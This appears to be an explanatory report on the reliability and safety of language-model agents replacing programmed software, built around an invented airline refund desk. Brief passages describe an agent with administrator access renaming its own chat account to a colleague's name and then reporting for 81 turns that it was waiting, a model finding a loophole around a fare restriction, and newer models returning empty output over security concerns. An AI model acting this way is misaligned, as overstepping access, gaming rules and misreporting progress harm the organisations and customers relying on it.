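# Safety and reliability when language-model agents replace explicitly programmed systems

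## What changes when an agent replaces a program

Most of the software that organisations run consists of *programmed systems*, which follow rules that people worked out in advance and wrote as code. Examples include payroll systems, booking forms and scripts that copy figures between databases. In the last few years organisations have begun to give some of the same work to *agents*. An agent is built around a language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop. The model produces a request to use a tool, such as a database search or a payment function. The software carries out the request and feeds back the result, and the model then produces the next request, without anyone having laid out the steps beforehand.

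*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists document processing, customer queries and work on live program code among the jobs that organisations already give to agents. People used to do some of these jobs, and programs did others. When an agent replaces a program, the organisation gives up a system whose rules it could read line by line. It still needs to know how often the agent will go wrong and how bad the damage could be.

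### One refund request at two desks

An invented airline refund desk can serve as an example. Its rule comes from the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test for customer-service agents. Under that policy, passengers can cancel if they booked within the last 24 hours, the airline has cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or their insurance covers the reason. An uninsured passenger on the cheapest fare, whose flight is running as planned, therefore cannot get a refund more than 24 hours after booking.

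A passenger who bought such a ticket thirty hours ago wants a refund because her mother has gone into hospital.

At the programmed desk she opens a form, types in her booking number and picks a reason from a menu. The menu has no entry for a sick parent, so she picks "other". The program fetches her booking, subtracts the booking time from the present time and gets 30. Then it reaches these lines:

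```
if fare == "basic_economy" and hours_since_booking > 24:
    refuse(booking)
else:
    pay_refund(booking)
```

Because 30 is more than 24, a refusal appears on her screen. Nothing she could type in the reason box would change that. The computer is carrying out a decision that a programmer made, perhaps years earlier, by writing the comparison.

When an agent handles refunds, the rule is a sentence in a policy document: "Basic economy tickets cannot be refunded more than 24 hours after booking." The passenger explains her situation in her own words. The software around the model, called the *harness*, then assembles one long text containing a few lines of instruction, the policy, the current date and time, a description of each tool, and her message. (The template in *τ²-Bench* works this way, with the policy pasted below an instruction to be helpful and always follow the policy.) The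 model responds with a request to look up the booking. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and passes the full text back to the model. The model then produces either a reply telling her that the deadline has passed or a call to the refund tool with her booking number.

The model makes the decision in that last output. It has to find the one sentence that applies in several pages of text, take the booking time from the database record, calculate the interval, and refuse in reply to a message about a hospital. If it calls the refund tool instead, and the tool pays without checking the rules, the money is gone. *τ²-Bench* includes tools like this, and its policy for the agent contains the warning "The API does not check that cancellation rules are met" (an API is the interface through which one piece of software calls another).

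Reid and colleagues describe the loop as planning, acting and observing, where "planning" means only output that one would associate with planning in a person. In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, the loop ends when the model calls a designated final tool or replies without calling any tool. Errors or a cap on the number of turns can also end it. Chess engines and rule-based automation loop too, as Reid and colleagues point out. The important difference at the refund desk is that the model chooses the next step based on its reading of a text, rather than following a branch in the code.

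Real systems often mix the two designs. In *τ-bench*, the forerunner of the test above, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) deliberately put some rules into the tools and left others in the policy document. The exchange tool of their simulated online shop looks up the order and returns an error unless the goods have arrived. Such code acts as a *gate*, which checks an action the agent proposes and blocks it if it is forbidden. The airline's baggage allowances, however, are only in the policy document. The agent works out how many bags to charge for, and the booking tool accepts whatever number it receives.

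A gate enforces only its own rule. One simulated shopper wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The policy allows one exchange per order and requires the agent to collect all the items first. The agent exchanged only one item. The tool's code then marked the order "exchange requested" and would have rejected a second exchange. The agent broke no rule in the code, but the shopper got only half of what he had asked for.

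To test how much the document steers the agent, Yao and colleagues deleted it. With the model GPT-4o, success fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks, because the shop's rules are close to common sense and the agent mostly got by without them. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these success rates are out of date, but the difference between the two domains still shows that an agent may do what a rule requires without being influenced by the rule.

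A written instruction can also permit more than its author intended. The airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets every passenger change cabin. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes how the model responded to a customer who wanted to move such a booking by two days. It proposed upgrading the cabin first and then changing the flights, which the rules for the higher cabin allow. The test scored this as a failure because the expected response was a refusal. Anthropic considers the route legitimate, but grants that in other settings a clever path around a restriction could count as gaming the rules. The model's system card, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, mentions a second route, cancelling and rebooking, and reports that the behaviour stopped once the policy spelled out that the airline meant to rule out every path to a modification. A programmed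 booking system with the same two rules would have had the same loophole, but passengers would have had to find it themselves instead of having an agent suggest it.

### What the words mean

Success or failure at the refund desk depends on the whole *deployment*, meaning the model together with its instructions, policy documents, tools, permissions and surroundings. Deleting one document changed GPT-4o's results on the airline tasks by a factor of three, and one clearer passage closed the loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 had found. The model stayed the same in each case. For the same reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the model and harness together.

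A *run* is one attempt at one task, from request to finish, such as the passenger's Tuesday conversation. Its *run record* is the stored sequence of messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic calls these a trial and a transcript, and distinguishes both from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. An agent may end a conversation by writing that the refund is on its way when the payment database contains no refund. That would be a *silent failure*, because no error message appears and the last line of the record looks like success.

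Calling a run a failure requires a *specification*, a statement of what the system must and must not do that is exact enough to test against. *Verification* checks whether a system meets its specification. *Validation* is the wider task of gathering evidence that the system does what its users need in the setting where they use it. The baggage rules show how a system can pass verification but fail validation. In the 2024 policy, silver and gold members flying business both get three free bags. The 2025 version gives gold members four. The earlier figure looks like a mistake, but an agent that charged a gold member for a fourth bag under the 2024 policy would have followed the text exactly and passed verification.

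Exact specifications are hard to write even on a small scale. The *τ-bench* airline domain has fifty tasks, each with one correct final database state. Its designers refined the tasks by running an agent and reading the results. Princeton HAL's later curated version, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps only 26 of them. The curators removed tasks with wrong answer keys, tasks whose keys required cancellations that the policy forbids, and tasks too vague to have a single answer. An agent would have failed some of these tasks by following the policy.

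*Assurance* is justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe and reliable, or the work of producing that confidence. It relies on verification and validation, which are both harder for an agent than for a program, partly because an agent may act differently when given the same request twice.

*Reliability* concerns how often a system fails on the mix of requests it meets in real use, which engineers call its *operational profile*. One figure is seldom enough for an agent. Suppose the refund agent handles one kind of request correctly in 75% of runs. If runs are independent, the chance that three in a row all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, as Anthropic calculates, while the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or above 98%. The measure pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all k runs; the older pass@k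 counts tasks on which at least one run succeeds. Pass@k may matter more to someone who can try three drafts of a program and keep the best, but pass^k matters to an airline because each passenger gets only one run. Pass^k captures *consistency*, the degree to which repeated runs of the same task give the same outcome.

*Safety* concerns how much harm follows when the system fails. Suppose two refund desks each mishandle one request in a hundred. The first desk's errors are all easy cases sent to a human clerk, which wastes ten minutes. The second desk's errors are refunds paid into strangers' accounts. The desks are equally reliable, but the first is safer. A failure whose harm is large or impossible to undo is a *severe failure*, and a system may fail very rarely but have mostly severe failures. Conversely, a desk that passed every request to a clerk would be extremely safe but useless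 to the airline.

### Why organisations switch

The most obvious reason to replace a program with an agent is that people describe their problems in free text. A programmed service desk can handle a booking number and a menu choice, but not three paragraphs about a hospital, a connecting flight and a promise made on the phone. OpenAI recommends agents for work that depends on free text, such as home insurance claims, for decisions full of exceptions, such as refund approvals, and for sets of rules so tangled that every update is expensive or introduces errors. OpenAI sells the models, but its list agrees with what sources with less commercial interest describe.

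Exceptions take a programmer a lot of work because someone has to foresee each one. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025), a case study on changing programs written in RAPID, a language for industrial robots, compares a language model with conventional hand-written software for analysing the robot code. The model handled the corner cases without anyone having listed them. The conventional tool would have needed separate handling for every variant and for the ways variants combine, and would have had difficulty handling old or future code that departed from current conventions. This comparison of effort is the investigators' judgement, since they did not build both. They also cite the common advice to look for a simpler method before using machine learning.

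Much office automation consists of scripts that click through web pages as a clerk would, a technique called robotic process automation. Someone has to reconfigure the script whenever a page's layout changes. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), which compares such scripts with agents in healthcare, draws on earlier work that found agents better at adapting to changed pages, though possibly more expensive to run in large volumes. An agent that looks up flights on a partner airline's website for the refund desk may well still find the button it needs after a redesign.

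Using agents may also shorten development, and controlled experiments can measure the time saved. A refunds manager can change "24 hours" to "48 hours" in an agent's instructions in a minute. This ease is also a hazard, because the edit changes the behaviour of the whole deployment and may get none of the review that a code change would.

Organisations generally adopt agents to raise productivity and save labour, rather than because they expect agents to be safer. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, focusing on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use, and interviewed twenty teams. Of those who gave their reasons for deploying an agent, 80% named higher productivity, 72% named fewer hours of human work, and only 12% named reduced risk.

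Among respondents who had evaluated an alternative, 83% preferred the agent, but this is only weak evidence about how agents compare with programs. The alternatives included human labour as well as software. Many of the interviewed teams had automated work that staff used to do by hand, so an agent that took several minutes was still about ten times faster. A team that had tried an agent and gone back to its script would have had no deployed agent to report on. Pan and colleagues also warn that the sample probably leans towards their own professional networks. The same practitioners named reliability as their greatest difficulty, and 68% of the systems take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

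### Programs fail too

The programmed desk is an imperfect standard for judging the agent. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) summarizes the classical promise as a guaranteed output for a given input, "modulo bugs", and that exception includes many failures. Suppose the booking database stamps its records with New York time and the refund program reads a clock in London, five hours ahead. Every passenger then loses the refund after nineteen hours instead of twenty-four, until somebody notices the error.

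A program can also fail its users without having a bug. Perhaps the airline's clerks have always waived the deadline for family emergencies, but nobody told the programmer. The code then passes verification and runs as written, yet it refuses the passenger with the sick mother, whom the airline would have wanted to help.

An airline choosing between the two desks therefore has to compare their errors. The programmed desk wrongly refuses some people and leaves many awkward cases for the clerks. The agent may leave fewer of those cases, but it may occasionally pay out money that no rule allows. For tasks with little free text, few exceptions and no complicated set of rules, OpenAI acknowledges that "a deterministic solution may suffice", meaning a program that always gives the same answer to the same input. The airline can also divide the job, letting the agent read the letter while a line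 of code in the refund tool still does the 24-hour comparison.

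## Why the usual ways of validating software do not carry over

An airline can trust the 24-hour rule in its refund program without trying the program on every booking it will ever sell. A few tests are enough, because the tests do not stand alone. Confidence in a well-run program has five supports:

1. Someone can trace each requirement to the code that carries it out.
2. People and analysis tools can read that code, and can sometimes prove facts about it.
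3. A test gives the same result every time.
4. Inputs fall into classes that the same branch of code handles, so one test speaks for many inputs.
5. A change affects a part of the program that engineers can identify and test again.

An agent weakens all five, for different reasons. Engineers know how to fix some of the resulting problems, but the rest come from the way language models work.

### From the requirement to the code

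At the programmed desk, a reviewer can start from the rule about basic economy tickets and find the line of code that implements it. The reviewer can also work backwards from the code to the requirements, and somebody has to explain or delete any line that doesn't implement one.

The agent's refusal can be traced only as far as the policy document. The model's *weights*, billions of numbers adjusted during training, turn the rule into a refusal, and nobody can identify which weights are responsible for the refund rule. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies that use AI, treats the prompt as a behavioural specification. In an ordinary project a reviewer could compare the specification with the code, but here there is no code to compare it with.

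The deleted shop policy and the cabin upgrade showed that an agent's behaviour can agree with a rule without depending on it, or depart from what the rule's author intended. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes a more damaging mismatch, in which the output breaks a business rule but has the right form, so the software accepts it and the failure is silent.

Vendors do not describe their models' behaviour exactly enough to test against. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) therefore proposes that each organisation write its own description, called a production contract. The paper's example, for an agent that writes database code, requires that more than 95% of the code pass its tests and that every structured output have valid formatting. Testers can use such a contract to decide what to check, but not to find the part of the model that meets each requirement.

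### Logic that people can read

The refund code has only two paths, so anyone who reads it can conclude that no basic economy booking older than 24 hours will get a refund, whatever the passenger's name or reason. That conclusion also holds for future bookings, which no amount of testing could establish. For larger programs, engineers use tools that analyse code without running it, and for the most critical parts they write mathematical proofs.

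Safety-critical software often uses a *state machine*, an explicit list of the conditions the system can be in and the permitted moves between them. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) contrasts this with an agent, which has no such list and whose sequence of steps emerges as the model generates text. Yu and colleagues see a paradox in people wanting predictable systems for high-stakes work but building them around a component whose decisions nobody can verify.

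The main obstacle remains even when an engineer has the weights and can print every number in the calculation. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe the steps in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial that uses a refund agent as its example. Software splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Many layers of arithmetic turn these into a list of numbers, and a final multiplication turns that list into a score for every possible next token. The engineer can follow every step and still not find a place where the model compares 30 with 24.

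Many agents also write out some reasoning before they act. Although this resembles logic that a reviewer could read, Hydari and Iqbal point out that it is itself a generated sequence of tokens. It can help an investigator understand one run, but it does not constrain what the agent does in later runs.

Reviewers can still read the harness and the tools, including any gate, because these are ordinary code.

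### Getting the same answer twice

Engineers keep test cases with known right answers and rerun them after every change. If a case that passed before the change now fails, they suspect the change. This works only if passing cases keep passing when nothing has changed.

An agent's cases can do that, partly by design. After the model has scored the possible next tokens, the software usually picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. The probability of token *i*, with score zᵢ, is

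pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called the *temperature*. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case with four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a question, or deny the request. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1 the probabilities come to 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%, so about one run in fifty begins with a denial. At temperature 0.5 the look-up rises to 86.9% and the denial falls to about 0.1%.

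Identical requests often get different answers even when the temperature is set to zero. The formula would divide by zero at this setting, so the software instead always takes the token with the highest score, which should remove the variation.

The explanation starts with rounding, because computers store the scores as *floating-point numbers*, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three. If it adds 4 to 1000, it gets 1004 and stores 1000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, then 1008, which it stores as 1010. The total depends on the order of the additions, and a language model performs a huge number of additions for each token.

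Rounding would produce the same errors every time if the machine always added in the same order. The order changes because a server collects requests that arrive together into a *batch* and processes them at once, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the server is, so the answer to the passenger with the sick mother may depend on how many other people are using the same model. A common theory is that the order changes because the many parallel processors on a graphics chip might finish in a different order on each run. However, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result each time.

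Most of these differences are too small to affect the choice of token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they matter when two tokens have nearly equal scores, because a change in the last digit can then change which one scores higher. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the answers can then diverge further. Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

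*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same effect in a smaller Qwen model. One prompt ran alone and in four kinds of batch. Only the batch of eight changed the answer, starting at the 58th token. Because the test used a single prompt, it doesn't measure how often such changes happen.

Both answers about Feynman are correct, but in a refund agent, a difference of a few tokens can determine whether the model calls the tool that looks up the order or the one that escalates the case. The two tools return different text for the model's next step, so two runs of the same request may end with different decisions.

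Thinking Machines Lab removed this source of variation by rewriting the calculations so that the additions keep the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate test with a small model, an early version took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26. Differences between types of chip can also change the output, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a remedy for those with less overhead than earlier ones. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproducibility is "a *tractable engineering problem*", and these results support that view.

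However, an airline that rents its model over the internet depends on the vendor to apply the fix, and may not even be able to set the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that requests that set the temperature can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model released in October 2026. Outside the model, the booking database, the clock and the partner airlines' websites also change between runs.

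Variation also makes real faults harder to notice. In August and September 2025, three bugs in the ordinary code that serves Anthropic's Claude models made the models' answers worse. Chishti and colleagues cite routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to one model. According to InfoQ (2025), the trouble looked at first like normal variation, and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted missing the problems for too long. Engineers would probably have spotted the bugs sooner in a system whose output they expected to stay the same.

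### One test for many inputs

The airline could make the agent always give the same answer to the same message by running the model on its own machines, fixing the order of the additions and freezing a copy of the database. But the next passenger will write a different message, and the airline still cannot be sure what the agent will do.

At the programmed desk, one test can cover many cases. If the program refuses a basic economy refund at 30 hours, it will also refuse at 31 and at 300, because the same comparison handles all three. Testers call this *equivalence partitioning*. They also use *boundary value analysis*, which here means testing at the 24-hour limit and just past it, at 25 hours, in case a programmer wrote "at least" instead of "more than". *Mutation testing* plants small errors in the code to see whether the tests catch them.

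Chishti and colleagues note that testers of language models have no comparable way to decide which inputs they have covered. Part of the reason is the number of possible messages. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens. A passenger could type any of these into the reason box on the programmed desk's form, but the code never uses that text, so they all belong to one class for the refund decision. The agent does use the message to calculate its decision, and no branch in the code shows which messages belong to the same class.

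One passenger may write that she booked "thirty hours ago", and another that he booked "the night before last, just before midnight, Tokyo time". A clerk would apply the same rule to both. Vinay cites earlier research in which small changes in wording, layout or order considerably altered a model's behaviour even though the meaning stayed the same. A good model will handle most rewordings correctly, but a correct answer to one wording does not guarantee a correct answer to the next, and nothing in the deployment shows testers in advance which wordings the model will get wrong.

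Software can be repeatable without being predictable. An extreme example is a *hash function*, which turns a file into a short fingerprint. It always gives the same fingerprint for the same file, but changing one letter scrambles the whole fingerprint. Agents are far less erratic than that but less orderly than a rule that compares a number with 24, and the airline can find out where its own agent falls between the two only by trying many messages.

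Alenezi describes such trials as a move from yes-or-no correctness to statistical correctness, and remarks that a 94% success rate may be fine in one setting and useless in another. The rate also holds only for messages like those in the test, and the number of trials needed to learn anything about rare errors is a separate problem.

Repeatability is still useful. Hydari and Iqbal recommend using fixed settings and recorded tool results to replay a bad run and find where it went wrong. They add that such replays do not show that the agent will behave the same way in production.

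### Keeping a change in its place

When the airline extends its deadline to 48 hours, a programmer edits one number, searches for the parts of the program that use it, and reruns the tests for those parts. The baggage calculator does not use the number, so it needs no new test. The program also uses *libraries*, which are code written by other people, but the programmer can pin a library to one version. *AI Assurance* observes that a pinned version will work the same way years from now.

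An edit to a prompt is harder to contain, because the model processes the whole text for every decision. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives an example from April 2026. To make its programming agent, Claude Code, less wordy, the company added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. While investigating complaints from users, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop for two models. The instruction, in combination with other edits, had made the agent worse at programming, and Anthropic withdrew it four days after release.

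Other changes reach the airline without any action by its staff. Some vendors let customers request a model by a general name and later put a different model behind that name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that DeepSeek's name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a customer using it throughout would have had ten different models without editing any code.

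Pinning a model version helps, but less than pinning a software library does. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind a given model ID will not change, but states that the software around the model can. That software includes the filters for unsafe content and the code that picks tokens, and changes to it occasionally alter the model's behaviour slightly. Of the nine vendors that Abraham and Bucknall examined, five documented a way to pin a model. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests was the one in its published safety tests. Such a check is technically feasible, since the hosting company Replicate labels each model with a fingerprint computed from its contents, which customers can check. An airline that runs an open model on its own machines avoids silent changes altogether, but has to do the vendor's work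 itself.

Providers also retire pinned models. *AI Assurance* puts the usual life of a hosted model at twelve to eighteen months. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, giving customers two months to move. That version was then a year old, going by the date in its name. Given the same prompt, the replacement may apply an instruction more strictly or interpret an ambiguous phrase differently.

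A new model can be better on average and still get wrong some cases that the old one got right, which researchers call *negative flips*. Chishti and colleagues looked for them by hand, using 25 prompts and seven Claude models. On one prompt with missing data, the small and old Haiku 3.5 produced the structured output, while three newer models, including the much stronger Opus 4.6, returned it empty because of security concerns. The newer behaviour may well be more sensible, but a program waiting for the data would have stopped working.

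They also saw a database function pass every test one day and fail one the next, with the same named model, and suspected a silent update. The evidence for that is weak because they ran each prompt only three to five times, through a public web interface that gave them no control over sampling. Ordinary variation could explain the failure just as well. An airline whose agent performed worse from one day to the next would have the same trouble telling a silent update from ordinary variation.

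An organisation's own procedures may not catch such changes either. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a vendor's release is not a change the organisation has made, so its usual change control would not respond to it. The paper proposes suspending the agent until it has passed its checks again. A refund desk would then have to keep clerks ready to take over or make passengers wait.

### Large programs are opaque too

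Few people at an airline have read all of its software, and nobody has tested every path through it, so replacing this software with agents may seem to change little.

Anthropic's account of its troubles in April 2026 describes a bug that supports this objection. To save costs, engineers wanted Claude Code to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break. A mistake in ordinary code made it keep discarding reasoning at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The mistake got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. Finding the cause took more than a week.

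Once the engineers had found the bug, however, they could say exactly what was wrong. A step that should have happened once was happening every time. This explained the forgetfulness and probably also a separate complaint that users were reaching their usage limits too fast. The engineers corrected the code. For the harmful instruction about length, they had only a plausible general explanation, that the newer of the two models does better on hard problems when it writes more. There was no faulty step to correct, so they could only delete the instruction and test again.

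Programmers can also keep the important part of a large program in a small piece of code. A million lines of airline software may be too much for anyone to understand, but if every refund has to pass through one function, a reviewer can read that function and test it alone. Nobody can isolate the part of a language model that decides refunds and check it in this way.

The objection still partly holds for old, tangled systems and for programs whose parallel parts can interfere with each other depending on timing. Confidence in these systems rests largely on tests and years of use, much as it does for an agent. Software also relied on unpredictable outside services before language models. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that such services usually come with version numbers and agreed levels of performance, which language-model vendors provide only in part.

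### Better models, and looking inside them

Models have improved quickly, and an airline that handles refunds with a better model will get fewer of them wrong. The model's output may also vary less, because rounding errors don't change which token ranks first when the right one leads by a wide margin. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* examines extra training meant to widen that margin.

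These improvements reduce the number of errors but give a reviewer nothing more to inspect. There is still no line of code that implements a given rule, and passing a test on one message still does not show that the agent will handle the next one correctly. Improvements also come as new models, each of which makes part of the earlier evidence out of date. Alenezi concludes that an agent is never finished and needs permanent monitoring.

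As models improve, agents become more reliable, but ordinary code also becomes easier to check. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the code containing the discarded-reasoning bug, Claude Opus 4.7, given access to all the relevant code, found the mistake, and the older Opus 4.6 did not.

*Interpretability* research aims to make inspection possible again by working out what the numbers inside a model represent. Researchers have found internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts and traced parts of the calculation behind particular outputs. This can reveal problems that tests miss. But interpretability could replace reading the refund code only if it showed that no message can lead the model to pay a forbidden refund, and no method available in late 2026 can show that for a large model. Anthropic's handling of the length instruction is an example of current practice.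 Anthropic had trained the model and had full access to its weights, yet its engineers identified the harmful line by deleting parts of the prompt and running tests.

Testing an agent therefore has to provide assurance that inspection and proof used to help provide. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 355 papers on building and maintaining agents and finds that testing accounted for the largest share of contributions and requirements accounted for the smallest. Most of the evidence came from controlled evaluations, with much less from agents in sustained use.

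## How fewer errors can still cause more harm

Testing an agent usually yields a success rate, which counts every error equally, however harmful. Suppose a refund agent handles 99.5% of requests correctly and the program it would replace handles 98%. The agent makes a quarter as many errors, but it may still do more damage if its errors are more serious.

Engineers therefore measure *risk* as frequency times severity, summed over the kinds of failure:

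risk = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + f₃s₃ + …

Here f is how many times a year one kind of failure happens, and s is the average harm it does each time. If the harm is in dollars, the sum is the *expected loss*, the average amount the system would lose per year over a very long time.

### A refund desk with two kinds of error

The figures in this example are invented. A program handles a million airline refund requests a year and gets 2% of them wrong. Each error costs the airline $20 in a clerk's time to correct. An agent gets only 0.5% wrong, and 99 in every 100 of its errors also cost $20, but the remaining one costs $20,000. For example, the agent might refund all forty tickets on a school trip booking, at $500 each, when only one pupil has dropped out.

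| | Errors costing $20 | Errors costing $20,000 | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 20,000 | 0 | $400,000 |
| Agent | 4,950 | 50 | $1,099,000 |

The agent loses almost three times as much as the program. To find the break-even point, let x be the number of severe failures among the agent's 5,000 errors, and set its loss equal to the program's:

20,000x + 20(5,000 − x) = 400,000

This gives x = 300,000 / 19,980, or about 15. To break even, the agent must keep severe failures to about 15 per million requests, and confirming a rate that low takes a great many tests. Even if the agent made no minor errors, the break-even point would rise only to 20 per million.

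A small airline might never notice that replacing its program with an agent was a bad choice. With 10,000 requests a year, the program's errors would cost $4,000 a year, while the agent's would cost about $11,000 on average. But the agent would have a severe failure only about once every two years. In about six years out of ten it would have none, and its errors would cost only about $1,000.

The result also depends on how much more weight severe errors get than minor ones. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score an agent's safety by multiplying the probability that it breaks a rule by the average severity when it does. They give low, medium and high severity the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If a $20 error is low and a $20,000 error is high, the program in the example scores 0.995 out of 1 and the agent scores 0.9987, so the agent looks safer.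 This scale treats the $20,000 error as only four times as severe as the $20 one, though it costs a thousand times as much. Such weights can be used to rank models on a benchmark, where errors have no price, but an airline has to use its own costs. Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall average because averaging would hide rare disasters.

Even when accuracy is very high, the loss depends on how many of the remaining errors are severe. *New Paper*, a summary for general readers by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, suggests that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate. At 99.9%, the refund agent would make 1,000 errors a year, which would cost $20,000 if all were cheap, about $220,000 if 1% were severe, and $20 million if all were severe.

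### What makes a rare error expensive

Each of the program's errors costs little because its refund function can only pay back the price of one ticket. People tend to give agents broader tools so that they can handle requests nobody foresaw. If an agent's payment tool accepts any amount, one wrong call can empty the account. Capping each payment at $1,000 would cut the agent's yearly loss in the example from $1.1 million to at most $149,000, without making the agent any more accurate.

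*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which broad permissions let an agent do lasting damage during a small task. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking Alex up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and never changed the name back. It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

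Restarting that agent from a saved copy would not have undone the renaming, because the name was stored in the chat system. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in only 35. That number is approximate because it relies on a language model's single reading of each run.

Retrying a failed action can also do harm. When an ordinary program sends a payment request and gets no answer, it can resend the request with the same identifying key, and the bank ignores the duplicate. An agent's model instead generates a new request. Wang and colleagues point out that this request may differ from the first, so a key derived from the first may not match, and the bank may pay twice.

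The harm from an error also depends on how many times it happens before anyone notices. A desk that receives a million requests a year handles about 19,000 a week. A fault that affects one request in a hundred will reach about 190 passengers in a week, while a clerk who handles 250 requests in that time and has the same misunderstanding would affect two or three. Programs work just as fast as agents, but a program often stops with an error message when something unexpected happens. An agent may instead produce a plausible reply, so the failure can go unnoticed for much longer.

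The software around the model, called the harness, can also hide failures. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs of one system and found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written, so anyone who saw only the answer would not have known that the work had stopped early.

### The same mistake in many organisations

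A clerk who misunderstands the refund rules affects one airline. If a hundred airlines use the same model, a passenger's message that gets a wrong answer at one airline may get the same wrong answer at the others.

Sharing a model can make failures happen at the same time without changing the expected loss. Suppose each of a hundred airlines has a 1% chance per year of a disastrous failure. If the failures are independent, about one airline has a failure in a typical year, and ten in the same year would almost never happen. If all the failures have a common cause, nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year all hundred airlines fail together. Both cases average one failure a year, but the banks and regulators that could help one airline could not help a hundred at once.

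Each airline may still have good reason to choose the popular model. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than independent, less accurate judges would.

Buying models from different vendors gives some protection against shared errors, though probably less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies.

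Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked people at random, 0.75²⁰ of the applicants, or about 0.3%, would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been weak candidates whom any careful reader would have rejected, so errors may not account for the whole 20%.

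Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects more generally that claims of excessive agreement depend on how one defines independence and on which models and questions one compares. This weakens the comparison with random choice, since even unrelated models would tend to choose the same wrong option if it looked plausible. Whatever its cause, the agreement still makes a second model less useful to an airline that wants it to catch the first one's mistakes.

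Combining forecasts from several copies of the same model can be less accurate than using one copy. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of one model carried about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Together, the ten copies were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy.

### Small error rates over many steps

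A simple refund takes an agent a few steps, each consisting of a model output and usually a tool call. Rebooking a school group after a cancelled flight might take fifty. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the run, an n-step run succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, the fifty-step rebooking has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of success.

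Turning the formula round gives the longest task that an agent can finish with a chosen success rate s:

n = ln s / ln p

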